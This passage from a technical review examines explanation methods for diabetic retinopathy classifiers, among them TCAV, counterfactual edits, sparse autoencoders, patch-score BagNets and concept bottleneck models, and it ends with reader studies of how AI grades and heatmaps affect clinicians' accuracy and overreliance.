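The TCAV score for grade k is the share of photographs with that grade for which S(x) is positive. For example, if a layer has two units, v_C is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1), then S(x) = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. If S(x) is positive for 40 of 50 moderate photographs, the score for the moderate grade is 0.8.

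A concept's score measures how consistently it raises the raw score, regardless of the size of the increase. A concept that raises the raw score slightly in every photograph scores 1.0, while one that raises it a lot in 60% of photographs scores 0.6.

Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, produce some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different counterexamples, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

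They also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on captions they could measure. They trained the networks on everyday photographs with captions written on them, some of them wrong, then tested each network on photographs without captions to see how much it had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. When 50 people tried to judge the networks' reliance on captions from saliency maps, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

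### Concepts that did not behave as expected

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a five-grade DR network and discussed the results with a doctor. For proliferative disease, the signs doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. The researchers list laser scars among the diagnostic signs, although these scars show past treatment rather than active disease.

Microaneurysms scored high for mild disease, as expected. But so did a concept labelled HMA (probably haemorrhages and microaneurysms counted together), which is more typical of moderate disease. The network also often graded mild disease as moderate. The doctor wanted to reduce the importance it gave HMA for the mild grade.

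This might not help, because TCAV uses the raw score for one grade, while the network's answer depends on the scores for all grades. Suppose the raw scores for none, mild and moderate are 0, 2 and 1, which makes mild 67% likely (leaving out the two highest grades). A haemorrhage then adds 1 to the mild score and 3 to the moderate score. HMA has raised the mild score, but the probability of mild falls to 27% and that of moderate rises to 72%. A high TCAV score for HMA in mild disease is therefore compatible with a network that treats haemorrhages correctly. Applying TCAV to the difference between the mild and moderate raw scores would show which of the two grades HMA favours.

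Two related concepts tend to have similar vectors, so both may score highly in a network that responds to red dots of any kind. Kim and colleagues suggest training the linear classifier to separate one concept directly from the other, which gives a relative vector, and report using such vectors for DR.

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, ran a fuller test with public data. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on four collections, and it graded 81.2% of the test photographs correctly. For each of six lesion types, they used 45 photographs with the lesion and 20 sets of 45 without it, and balanced other lesions between the sets. They calculated the scores on 50 photographs of each grade.

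| Grade | Lesions with the highest TCAV scores |
|---|---|
| Mild | Microaneurysms |
| Moderate | IRMA, soft exudates, microaneurysms |
| Severe | Microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates, IRMA |
| Proliferative | New vessels, then hard exudates and haemorrhages |

Most of this fits the grading rules. The exception is intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA), which ranked first for moderate disease although clinicians associate them with severe disease. Storås and Sundgaard inspected the photographs and found IRMA in several graded as moderate. Those grades may be correct, because the ICDR scale requires *prominent* IRMA for the severe grade. A link between IRMA and the moderate grade could also partly explain why the network graded several severe eyes as moderate.

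The vector itself may be another cause. All the IRMA examples came from one collection, FGADR, and eyes with IRMA usually have more lesions of every kind. Balancing the examples for the presence of other lesions doesn't balance the number of those lesions, so the vector may partly represent extensive disease.

Storås and Sundgaard also cropped the example photographs to the area around the lesions, and got similar scores. They suggest that whole photographs are good enough, but note that the crops had to be at least 520 pixels wide, so cropping removed almost nothing from small photographs. The experiment can't show whether the microaneurysm vector depends on the microaneurysms themselves or on something else in the same eyes.

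### Editing the photograph until the diagnosis changes

A more direct test is to change the photograph and run the network again. Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, let software find the change. Starting from a photograph x₀, it looks for the image that the network considers most likely to be in a chosen class k, within a fixed distance of the original:

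x̃ = argmax log p(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε

The result is a counterfactual image. A larger ε allows a bigger change, and a smaller p concentrates the change in fewer pixels. The software can alter only pixels inside the retina.

This is almost the same calculation that attackers use to fool a network with invisible noise, which is easy to do with an ordinary network. The ordinary network's counterfactuals were only vaguely related to the lesions. Boreiko and colleagues therefore trained a second, robust network, using a loss that penalises changes in output caused by small changes to a photograph. The robust network was much less accurate, so they averaged the two networks' probabilities. The last column gives the IoU between the changed pixels and the lesions that experts had marked in 41 IDRiD photographs.

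| Network | Accuracy, Kaggle EyePACS | Accuracy, Messidor | Withstood an attack, Kaggle EyePACS | IoU with lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 89.5% | 15.2% | 0.07 |
| Robust | 78.4% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 0.13 |
| Average of the two | 89.7% | 87.9% | 19.4% | 0.13 |

When the software edited a photograph of a diseased eye so that the combined network classified it as healthy, it smoothed away exudates and other prominent lesions. In one photograph it left an artefact near the optic disc unchanged, which suggests that the network didn't treat the artefact as disease. When the software made the eye look more diseased, it added new lesions. This is good evidence that the lesions affect the network's output.

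Some edits were unrealistic. The software often covered a lesion with an artificial vessel instead of restoring the retina beneath it. This takes only a small change because haemorrhages and vessels have similar colours, and the network apparently treated a dark red line, unlike a dark red blot, as normal.

The combined network has the accuracy of its ordinary half and the IoU of its robust half. It gives an edited image a 99% probability of being healthy only if both halves rate the image as very likely healthy. Tiny changes are enough to alter the ordinary half's output, so the visible edits are mostly those needed to change the robust half's output. The edits may therefore be poor evidence of how the more accurate half classifies images.

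The experiment also left out microaneurysms almost entirely. Boreiko and colleagues excluded mild DR and shrank the photographs to 224 pixels, a size at which a typical microaneurysm is about one pixel wide.

Zang and colleagues applied their scan-editing network to a classifier trained on unaltered scans. The edits highlighted areas without blood flow but not microaneurysms, and the team concluded that the classifier did not use microaneurysms. A weaker conclusion is safer, because the editing network only had to change the scan enough to alter the diagnosis and could have left unchanged a sign that the classifier also used.

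Researchers can also choose what to change in an image. In *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026), software detected lesions in fundus photographs and painted over them with plausible retina. This had little effect on the predictions of RETFound, the retinal foundation model. Broad changes to the background that left the vessels and optic disc intact had a larger effect. The paper cautions that the software may have missed lesions or left traces of them, so RETFound could still have used them. The larger effect of the background changes is a reason to repeat the test for each DR grade, using lesions outlined by experts.

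### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list. It takes the numbers h with which a network describes an image, turns them into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and tries to rebuild the original from that list. In its simplest form:

z = the largest few entries of W · h, with the rest set to zero

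ĥ = Wᵀ · z

Training adjusts W to reduce the difference between h and ĥ. Because only a few entries can be active for any image, each entry tends to represent one recognisable thing. Researchers then name each entry after looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images, as represented by two foundation models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. For each of 100 features per foundation model, a language model wrote a description from example images, and a second copy of the language model tried to pick that description out of five. It succeeded for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features, compared with 20 expected by chance.

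On anatomical tasks, a classifier using only ten entries of BiomedParse's description had an AUC of about 0.80, compared with 0.907 using the full description. This is 87.8% of the full description's AUC, but guessing already has an AUC of 0.5, so the ten entries kept roughly three-quarters of the advantage over guessing.

Wesp and colleagues also ran their method on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The autoencoder reconstructed some of this copy's descriptions almost as accurately as those from the trained model, but they were of little use for classification, with AUCs of at most 0.65. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the entries are meaningful.

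None of the images were fundus photographs, and none showed disease. Other teams have applied sparse autoencoders to networks that outline brain tumours (*Med-SegLens*, 2026) and a related method to a chest X-ray classifier (*CXR-LanIC*, 2025). Nobody seems to have published a test on fundus photographs. *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models* (2026) comes closest, but it studies age-related macular degeneration rather than diabetic retinopathy. It links dimensions of a retinal model's image representations to drusen, pigment changes and advanced lesions.

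Drusen and pigment changes can cover much of the macula, whereas a single microaneurysm barely changes a description of the whole photograph. To look for microaneurysms, researchers would probably have to train the autoencoder on each grid cell separately. They could then switch off any entry that responded to red dots and check whether the classifier regraded eyes with mild retinopathy as healthy.

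## Classifiers designed to show their evidence

Some developers build networks whose calculation a person can follow, instead of using dissection, concept vectors or sparse autoencoders to work out what a trained network detects. Some of these networks add up scores for small pieces of the photograph, while others predict lesions first and work out the grade from them. Both designs can reduce accuracy, and the grade may still depend on something the displayed evidence leaves out.

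### Adding up scores for small patches

Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues introduced the sparse BagNet for DR in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (2023). It is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 ones, so each cell of the last layer depends on only a 33-by-33-pixel patch of the image. The patches start 8 pixels apart, so a 512-pixel photograph has about 60 by 60 overlapping patches, each covering about 0.86 mm of retina.

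The BagNet also reverses the last two steps of an ordinary classifier, so that the weighting comes before the averaging. It first computes a score for class c in every patch, then averages the N² patch scores:

A_c(i, j) = Σ_k v_kc · a_k(i, j)

S_c = (1/N²) · Σ A_c(i, j)

Both orders give the same S_c, but the second produces a map of patch scores on the way. If the only classes are "DR" and "no DR", the probability depends on the difference between their scores. Writing A for this difference in each patch:

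P(DR) = 1 / (1 + exp(−average of A))

Suppose a photograph has only 16 patches, with these values of A:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The values add up to 20, so the average is 1.25 and the probability of DR is 78%. If the patch with 20 had scored 0, the probability would be 50%. The map gives each patch's contribution exactly, which a heatmap computed after training often can't do. Grad-CAM does similar arithmetic, but each of its cells depends on a much wider area of the photograph.

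A map can be exact and still be unreadable. If eight patches scored 6 and the other eight −3.5, the sum would again be 20, but every patch would seem to matter. The sparse BagNet therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ |A_c(i, j)|

In the example, the absolute values add up to 36 for the first map and 76 for the second, so training favours the first. On 15 photographs with marked lesions, the penalty raised the share of positive patches that contained a lesion from 21.9% to 79.1%. When the ophthalmologist re-examined the remaining positive patches, she thought almost all of them probably contained lesions she had missed.

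### Accuracy against a standard network

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a sparse BagNet and an ordinary ResNet-50 on Kaggle EyePACS photographs to detect any DR, including mild disease. Software had first discarded nearly half of the photographs for poor quality. The researchers tested both networks, without retraining, on new photographs from EyePACS and on ten other collections. Each cell in the table below gives the BagNet's result and then the ResNet-50's.

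| Test collection | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle EyePACS | 0.906 / 0.914 | 0.904 / 0.935 | 0.709 / 0.765 | 0.977 / 0.967 |
| DDR | 0.825 / 0.887 | 0.926 / 0.963 | 0.669 / 0.800 | 0.980 / 0.973 |
| Messidor-2 | 0.829 / 0.851 | 0.876 / 0.925 | 0.750 / 0.794 | 0.886 / 0.893 |
| APTOS | 0.973 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.972 | 0.982 / 0.942 | 0.965 / 0.956 |

The BagNet was more accurate than the ResNet-50 on five of the ten outside collections and less accurate on the rest. Djoumessi and colleagues call its performance comparable, which is fair for accuracy but overstates its AUC on Kaggle EyePACS, where the two networks' confidence intervals do not overlap. Of the 1,838 photographs of diseased eyes in that test, the BagNet missed about 535 and the ResNet-50 about 432.

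The penalty reduces accuracy more for advanced disease. Djoumessi and colleagues also trained five-grade versions in the 2023 study. Adding the penalty lowered overall accuracy only from 86.4% to 85.0%, but the sparse version classified no severe eyes correctly and graded 95% of them as moderate. It graded 22% of proliferative eyes correctly.

They suggest that the BagNet's design is unsuited to the larger lesions in these eyes. But the version without the penalty used patches of the same size and correctly graded 52% of severe and 43% of proliferative eyes, so the penalty must account for much of the loss. Overall accuracy barely reflects this loss because only about 4% of the photographs have these two grades.

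### What a lesion precision of 96% leaves out

For the 2025 study, three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 test photographs, 20 with mild and 45 with moderate DR. Software drew boxes around the highest-scoring patches, up to 12 per photograph. Djoumessi and colleagues report that 96.0% of the boxes contained a marked lesion, although a table in their paper gives 94.1%.

Precision was 97.0% in moderate disease and 78.3% in mild disease. These figures average to the overall precision of 96.0% only if about 5% of the boxes came from eyes with mild disease. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects eyes with more lesions, where a box is more likely to contain one.

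Precision also does not measure how many lesions the boxes missed. Suppose an eye has 60 lesions and the software draws 12 boxes, each around a different one. Precision is 100%, but 48 lesions are outside the boxes. The team chose not to measure the share of lesions found because they had not trained the network to find every lesion. This is reasonable, but a doctor can't assume that the area outside the boxes is healthy.

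A box also counts as correct if the lesion is anywhere inside it. Each box is about 13 times as wide as a typical microaneurysm, so the precision does not show that the lesion itself produced the score.

Boxes from guided backpropagation on the ResNet-50 were much less precise, at 65.6% on the same photographs. Their precision on IDRiD was 14.0%, against 80.4% for the BagNet, and on DIARETDB1 it was zero, against 88.1%. A score of zero on photographs with many lesions is suspicious, especially as Ayhan and colleagues found that guided backpropagation matched the IDRiD outlines well. The way the software turned the heatmaps into boxes may be part of the cause.

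The BagNet's boxes were informative even for its false positives. Two clinicians looked at 30 photographs graded "no DR" that the model had classified as diseased with high confidence. The boxes typically contained microaneurysms, exudates or similar anomalies, which the clinicians considered too few or too slight for a diagnosis. Since one definite microaneurysm is enough for mild DR on the ICDR scale, some of these grades may have been wrong.

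### Letting patches exchange information

In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) inserted a transformer between the BagNet's patch features and its patch scores. The transformer combines each patch's features with those of nearby patches, and the network then scores the patches and averages the scores as before. The table gives five-grade results on Kaggle EyePACS.

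| Network | Accuracy | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 0.815 |
| Vision transformer | 81.1% | 0.708 |
| BagNet, no penalty | 85.9% | 0.826 |
| Hybrid, no penalty | 86.0% | 0.838 |
| Hybrid with penalty | 85.3% | 0.809 |

The hybrid's gain over the plain BagNet is tiny in accuracy and small in kappa, and the penalty removes it. The sparse hybrid's advantage is in its maps. On IDRiD, a larger share of its positive patches contained lesions than for any other network in the comparison. Removing its top-ranked patches also lowered the network's confidence fastest. Djoumessi and colleagues report that the hybrid had less trouble with late-stage disease than the sparse BagNet did.

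However, the hybrid's map is less strictly local. The transformer works in windows 10 cells wide, on the full grid and on a half-resolution copy, where each window covers about 185 pixels of the photograph, or 4.8 mm of retina. A high score at one position can therefore reflect a lesion several millimetres away, outside the highlighted patch, although the scores still add up exactly to the decision.

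### Predicting lesions first

A patch score has no name attached, so a doctor has to look at the patch and guess what the network found. A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues published in 2020, gives its evidence in words. One part g of the model turns the photograph x into scores for named lesions, and a second part f works out the grade from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

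Storås and Sundgaard ran TCAV tests on an ordinary DenseNet-121 and also built a model designed to show its evidence. It predicted whether each of six lesion types was present, and a logistic regression turned the six scores into a grade. Only one of their datasets, FGADR, had both grades and labels for all six lesion types, so they also trained a version with four lesion types on more photographs.

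| Network | FGADR: accuracy | FGADR: balanced accuracy | Four collections: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DenseNet-121 | 66.7% | 55.2% | 81.2% |
| Bottleneck, six lesions | 55.0% | 56.0% | 24.8% |
| Bottleneck, four lesions | 52.9% | 51.7% | 71.9% |

The six-lesion model matched the ordinary network in balanced accuracy on FGADR but failed on the wider test. FGADR has only 1,842 photographs, of which 101 show healthy eyes, whereas most photographs in the wider test do.

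The lesion labels also do not fully explain the grades. FGADR has 287 photographs with proliferative disease, but experts marked new vessels in only 49. A model trained on these labels has no labelled lesion to explain most of the proliferative grades.

Siebert (2025), in *Lightweight, Transparent, and Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, tried an even stricter bottleneck. A network trained on 43 IDRiD photographs outlined four lesion types, and software reduced each outline map to its average and maximum. A logistic regression then graded Kaggle EyePACS photographs using only these eight numbers. It reached an accuracy of 30.0% and a kappa of 0.12, compared with 63.7% and 0.62 for a standard convolutional network.

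Siebert then gave the grading part access to the outlining network's internal features. This raised accuracy to 56.8%, or 60.6% with a more flexible classifier. But those features can contain signs that don't appear in the outlines, so a doctor inspecting the outlines may not see what determined the grade. The experiment is a harsh test of the strict design, because the outlining network had trained on few photographs and nobody retrained it for the new collection.

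The classifier in *Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also uses information about which lesions tend to occur together. It first predicts a provisional grade directly from the photograph. It then adjusts its description of each lesion using a table of how often each pair of lesions occurs together at that grade, and predicts the final grade from the adjusted descriptions.

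On 2,334 DDR photographs with lesion labels, split into training, validation and test sets, the model reached 83.1% accuracy. A plain concept bottleneck reached 80.8%, and an ordinary network predicting lesions and grades side by side reached 81.3%. On MFIDDR, a larger collection, the figures were 75.5%, 73.0% and 73.7%. The bottleneck therefore need not reduce accuracy much when the model has suitable labels, though each result is an average of only three runs. All the networks received photographs of only 224 by 224 pixels, which makes microaneurysms hard to detect.

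For MFIDDR, ophthalmologists had to label the lesions in 25,848 photographs. Xu and colleagues also tried replacing such labels with ones from a network that outlines lesions and two language models that accept images, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy on DDR fell only to 81.8%, but the AUC for detecting lesions fell from 0.935 to 0.897. The prompt to the language models included each photograph's grade, so some of their labels may reflect the lesions that usually accompany that grade rather than those visible in the photograph.

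### When a clinician corrects a lesion

A concept bottleneck model lets a doctor correct its finding about a lesion and see the new grade at once. In one example from Storås and Sundgaard, the model missed the new vessels in an eye with proliferative retinopathy and graded it as severe nonproliferative. When they changed the score for new vessels to "present", the grade became proliferative.

They simulated such corrections across the FGADR test set by replacing wrong lesion scores with a typical high or low value. When they corrected only the photographs that the model had misgraded, balanced accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.4%. A doctor could not reproduce this gain, because it requires knowing in advance which grades are wrong. When they corrected lesion scores in all the photographs, balanced accuracy rose only to 59.0%, and plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%.

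One reason for the small gain is that the labels record whether an eye has haemorrhages but not how many, and the number can distinguish moderate from severe disease. This ambiguity affects a large part of FGADR, which has 595 moderate and 647 severe photographs.

The model by Xu and colleagues also lets a doctor correct the grade, and then revises its list of lesions to match. This improved lesion detection in their tests. But a list revised to match a grade is weaker evidence for that grade, because the model may list the lesions that usually accompany the grade, whether or not the image shows them.

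### Grade information hidden in lesion scores

A lesion score can carry information about the grade that its name doesn't convey. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and defines it as:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Here C_i is the true label for lesion i, Ĉ_i is the model's score for it, and Y is the grade. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

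Suppose 100 eyes with moderate retinopathy and 100 with severe retinopathy all have haemorrhages. The true label is "present" for every eye, so it gives 0 bits of information about an eye's grade. If the model's haemorrhage score is 0.80 for every moderate eye and 0.97 for every severe one, the score gives 1 bit, enough to separate the grades perfectly. The second part of the model can learn to call any eye above 0.9 severe, while the doctor sees only that haemorrhages are present.

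Leakage can cause a doctor's correction to produce a wrong grade. If a doctor confirms the haemorrhages in an eye with moderate retinopathy by raising their score from 0.80 to 1, the model will change the grade to severe.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a model by replacing all its concept scores with the true values. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on information outside the concepts. Accuracy fell by one point when Storås and Sundgaard corrected the wrongly predicted lesions, which is slight evidence of such reliance. But one point is only about two photographs in their test set.

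*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that accurate lesion detection doesn't rule out leakage. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which used synthetic data, concept embedding models leaked about twice as much as plain bottlenecks (0.098 against 0.052). These models, like the design by Xu and colleagues, describe each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score. A low leakage score is not always reassuring, because an energy-based model in the same study had almost no leakage (0.002) only because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

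Some leakage may be worth accepting. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that forcing a model to use only its named concepts can greatly reduce accuracy, as happened with Siebert's strict bottleneck. For DR, it may be better to add the missing concepts, such as the number of haemorrhages in each quadrant, so that the named concepts include the information needed for grading.

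### Learning lesion maps from grades alone

In 2021, Quellec and colleagues published ExplAIn, a classifier trained using only the grade of each photograph, without lesion labels. According to Siebert, a type of network used to outline objects produces detailed maps, and a small final part grades the photograph from them.

ExplAIn's training rewards finding all the lesions, which the BagNet's does not. The training program covers the areas marked as lesions on the network's map and runs the photograph through again with "no DR" as the correct answer. If the map missed a haemorrhage, the network can still detect disease in the covered photograph, and the loss rises. A second penalty, like the BagNet's, keeps the network from marking the whole retina.

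The maps are still imprecise. Siebert reports their agreement with the IDRiD outlines as the area under the precision-recall curve. The best average was less than 0.20, far below the score of a network trained on outlines. A network might also learn a shortcut from the covering step, treating covered areas as a sign of a healthy eye.

The region-matching method of Zhang and colleagues also learns from grades alone. It has 14 learned patterns, called lesion prototypes. Training pushes their responses down in healthy eyes and up in eyes with moderate or worse disease, but applies neither push to mild disease, because microaneurysms may be too small to register in the network's grid. Each prototype k gets a presence score x_k between 0 and 1, and the grade depends only on their weighted sum:

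z = α · Σ w_k · x_k

P(grade above r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − θ_r)))

If z is 3 and the threshold θ for "worse than moderate" is 4, that probability is 27%. A doctor can see how much each prototype added to z, but has to work out from examples what each one responds to.

### The number and position of lesions

Averaging discards position, which matters for several grading rules. Suppose one eye has 21 haemorrhages in each quadrant and another has 84 in a single quadrant. The first is severe under the 4-2-1 rule, and the second is moderate if it has no other signs. If the haemorrhages produce the same patch scores in both eyes, the BagNet gives both the same output. It also can't apply the rule about exudates within one disc diameter of the fovea, because a 0.86 mm patch is too small to show that distance.

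Zhang and colleagues have a related problem with counting, because each presence score averages the 8 or 16 strongest responses. Once that many places respond fully, further lesions add nothing to the score. In *PARAGraph*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) address both position and size by recording each lesion's type, area and coordinates relative to the optic disc and fovea. A second network then grades the eye from a graph of these lesions. They report good results on Messidor-2, APTOS and DDR, but the grade depends on detecting the lesions correctly.

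A lesion's position hardly matters when deciding whether an eye has any DR, because one microaneurysm anywhere is enough. The sparse BagNet is best suited to this task. It needs no lesion labels, and its patches are small enough for a doctor to check. If it relied on a laser scar or a speck of dust, a box around that feature could reveal the problem. Reliance on a colour cast would be harder to notice, because the cast could add a little to the score of every patch.

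Even a small patch can contain a microaneurysm, a piece of vessel and the surrounding colour, and a single score does not show how much each contributed. Comparing the scores before and after painting over the microaneurysm would help isolate its contribution. The result would be easy to interpret in a plain BagNet, because only the scores of patches that overlap the edit can change.

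## Whether explanations help people grade photographs

An explanation could help a person checking a classifier's output notice a lesion they had missed, or see that the network's grade depends on something irrelevant. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which doctors grade photographs with and without the software's help.

### Separating the explanation from the grade

A reader study needs at least three conditions. Readers grade some photographs unaided, some with the network's grade, and some with the grade and an explanation. Suppose they are right 70% of the time unaided, 80% with the grade, and 82% with both. Researchers who left out the grade-only condition would attribute all 12 percentage points of improvement to the explanation, although 10 of them came from the grade.

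A study can use the same readers in all three conditions or assign a comparable group to each. If it uses the same readers, the order of the conditions has to vary, because people get faster with practice and worse when tired. Some of the network's grades also have to be wrong, or readers can do well just by copying them.

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-stage study. Clinicians first diagnosed 154 fundus photographs unaided. They then saw the software's five most likely diseases, its five most likely lesions and a heatmap, and could change their answers. They rated the usefulness of each item separately, but because all three appeared together, the changed answers can't be attributed to the heatmap.

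### Google's study of grades and heatmaps

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) used all three conditions. Ten readers (nine practicing ophthalmologists and one retina fellow) graded 1,796 photographs on the five-step ICDR scale. In the second condition they saw a bar chart of the network's scores for the five grades, and in the third they also saw a heatmap made with integrated gradients.

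The last column below comes from an earlier abstract of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, which covers nine readers and 1,804 photographs.

| Condition | Sensitivity, moderate or worse DR | Specificity | Exact grade correct, eyes with DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% | 47.5% |
| Network's grades | 87.5% | 96.1% | 56.9% |
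| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% | 61.5% |

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the grades. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have moderate or worse disease, the grades would help readers find about 8 more cases and add 4 or 5 false positives. Adding the heatmap would help them find about 1 further case and add about 5 further false positives. The confidence intervals for the grades alone and the grades with the heatmap overlap, so the heatmap itself could have no effect on either figure.

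The heatmap looks more useful for choosing the exact grade in diseased eyes, but in patients without DR, showing readers grades plus heatmaps reduced their accuracy (p = 0.006). Readers were overcalling, since any wrong grade for a healthy eye is too high. The specificity in the table hardly reflects this because it counts a healthy eye graded as mild DR as correct. About 70% of the photographs showed no DR, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019), and the share is often higher in screening programmes.

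One likely reason for the overcalling is that a heatmap usually highlights something even in a healthy retina, and a doctor who looks closely at that spot may decide it is a microaneurysm. A screening system described in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* avoids this by marking regions only on photographs that the network classifies as positive. Its developers chose this approach partly because heatmaps had slowed the readers in Google's study.

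According to the earlier abstract, heatmaps helped more than grades alone in cases including poor photographs, diseased eyes about which the network was uncertain, and proliferative disease with signs that readers often missed, such as laser scars. The benefit in eyes with laser scars suggests that Google's network may have responded to traces of treatment.

Readers can also see some of the network's uncertainty in the bar chart. In one example from *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), two of three unaided doctors called a photograph with moderate DR healthy. The network also scored "no DR" highest, but it gave some weight to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw the scores graded the eye correctly. This is a single, chosen example, but it suggests how the scores can help even when the highest one is for the wrong grade.

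Both kinds of help made readers slower and more confident. Grading time fell over the course of the experiment in every condition, most sharply with heatmaps. Ehsan Rahimy, a co-author, said accuracy rose as grading time fell, according to Ophthalmology 360's *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. A short trial may therefore overestimate how much heatmaps slow readers down.

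### Boxes from the sparse BagNet

Djoumessi and colleagues tested the sparse BagNet, which adds up scores for small patches, with six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper. For each condition, the ophthalmologists judged whether each of 60 photographs showed any DR. Twenty photographs were healthy, 20 showed mild disease and 20 showed moderate disease. The explanation was a set of up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the row for moderate disease calculated from the other rows.

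| | Unaided | Network's answer and confidence | Answer, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| All photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The network's answer accounts for 14.7 of the 17.5 points gained overall. Djoumessi and colleagues emphasise that, compared with grading without help, accuracy on mild disease improved significantly only with the boxes. However, the boxes added 11.7 points over the network's answer alone, which could be chance (p = 0.13). The result is promising for the lesions that people find hardest to see, and a larger study could show whether the boxes help.

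The team chose the photographs so that the network was right on 15 of the 20 in each group. A reader who copied all the network's answers would have scored 75%, only slightly less than the readers scored with help.

The large gain on healthy eyes may also come partly from the labels. The network was trained on the Kaggle grades, which were also the reference standard here. Its answers therefore reflected how that collection's graders tended to label doubtful photographs, and readers who followed them would score higher even where the original grade was wrong.

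The boxes had their clearest effect on speed. Readers took about a quarter less time with them than with the network's answer alone. However, the paper describes the conditions as tasks 1, 2 and 3 and doesn't mention randomizing their order. If everyone did the boxes last, practice could explain some of the gain, though probably not all of it, because readers were no faster in the second task than in the first. Google's heatmaps slowed readers down, perhaps because a scattered map takes longer to check than a few boxes, or because choosing among five grades is harder than answering a yes-or-no question.

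### The Mexican trial

*Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System* (Noriega, Meizner and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 17 doctors training as retina specialists at an eye hospital in Mexico City. The photographs came from 100 patients, half of whom had referable DR. Each doctor judged 15 photographs unaided, 15 with the network's answer, and 15 with the answer plus a confidence bar and a heatmap made by layer-wise relevance propagation.

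| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Doctors with the answer | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Doctors with answer, confidence and heatmap | 91.5% | 79.0% |
| Network alone | 95.2% | 90.0% |

The doctors improved on both measures when they saw only the answer. They wrongly referred about 29 of 136 non-referable photographs with the fuller display, compared with about 13 of 121 with the answer alone. Nearly all the non-referable photographs came from healthy eyes, because only one of the 100 patients had mild disease. The result therefore resembles the overcalling in Google's study.

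The doctors always graded the unaided photographs first, so practice could have affected any comparison with those grades. The two assisted conditions alternated at random, so comparing them is fairer. But that comparison can't separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the confidence bar, because the bar appeared only with the heatmap. Some of the doctors said afterwards that the heatmaps were useful and the bar was confusing, so the bar may have hurt their grading.

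### When the software is wrong

Automation bias, or overreliance, is accepting a wrong output because it came from a machine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On cases with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

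*Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma* (Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect on fundus photographs. In the study, 45 ophthalmologists judged 120 photographs for glaucoma and its severity, first unaided and then with answers from a simulated AI system. The researchers made 30% of those answers wrong, always by one step of severity. Trainees were right on 66.5% of photographs when the system was right and 41.5% when it was wrong. For experts the figures were 62.3% and 52.7%. The ophthalmologists took slightly longer when the answer was wrong, which suggests that some of them noticed a conflict.

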